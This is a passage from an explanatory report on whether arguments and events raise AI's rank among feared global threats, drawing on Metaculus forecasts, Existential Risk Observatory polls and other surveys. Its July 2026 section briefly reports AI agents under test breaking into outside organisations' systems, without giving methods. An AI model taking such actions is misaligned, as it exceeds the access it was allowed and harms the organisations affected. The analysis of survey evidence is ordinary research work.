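Forecasts on the website Metaculus changed at about the same time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast chance of a global catastrophe rose from 30% in summer 2022 to 38% a year later, and the chance of one caused by AI rose from 6% to 15%. The forecast chance from all other causes therefore hardly changed, while AI's share of the total rose from about 20% to about 40%. New users with different views may have caused part of this change.

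In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a few of the tournament's participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not.

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans its open question about the causes of extinction in four survey rounds. The share who named AI among their three answers was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. If each round had about 300 respondents, the last increase is probably too large to be due to chance.

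This is evidence that AI's rank has changed, because people can name only three threats. But an answer counts as AI if it mentions "robots" or "computers", and some of the increase may reflect how easily AI comes to mind rather than a belief that it is more dangerous than war. The Observatory calls its method rough and says that some participants don't take all the questions seriously. Participants come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and may know more about AI than the average American. YouGov's polls, which use different questions, showed no clear rise up to autumn 2025.

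### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations' systems. Nobody's survival was at stake, but the incidents resembled loss of control much more closely than a chatbot's offensive posts do, so one might expect them to change how people rank AI.

The main 2026 surveys can't show whether the summer's incidents changed the rankings, because the UN, AXA and Chapman had all finished collecting answers by the end of June. The UN and Chapman didn't publish their results until the autumn, so readers could easily mistake the findings for reactions to the incidents. Concern about AI had already risen in all three surveys before the incidents happened.

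The Existential Risk Observatory's question could provide a comparison, but its latest result can't be used for this without the dates when people answered. A fair test would ask similar samples the same question before and after July. Even then, an increase alone would not show that the incidents caused it, because AI was already rising. The evidence would be stronger if AI rose faster after July than before, or if people who had heard about the incidents changed their rankings more than people who had not.

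### Concern and rank

Of the influences examined here, only the Zurich headlines raised concern in a randomised experiment, and their effect was small. The Harvard talk probably also raised concern, at least for an evening and among people who knew little about the subject. Neither study shows that AI overtook another threat. The release of ChatGPT probably did raise AI's rank among AXA's experts and Metaculus forecasters. Months of debate between specialists and superforecasters did little to change their concern about AI or where they ranked it.

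An argument or event that increases concern about AI may not change AI's rank, because it can also increase concern about other threats. To raise AI's rank, it has to increase concern about AI more than concern about the threats ranked above it.
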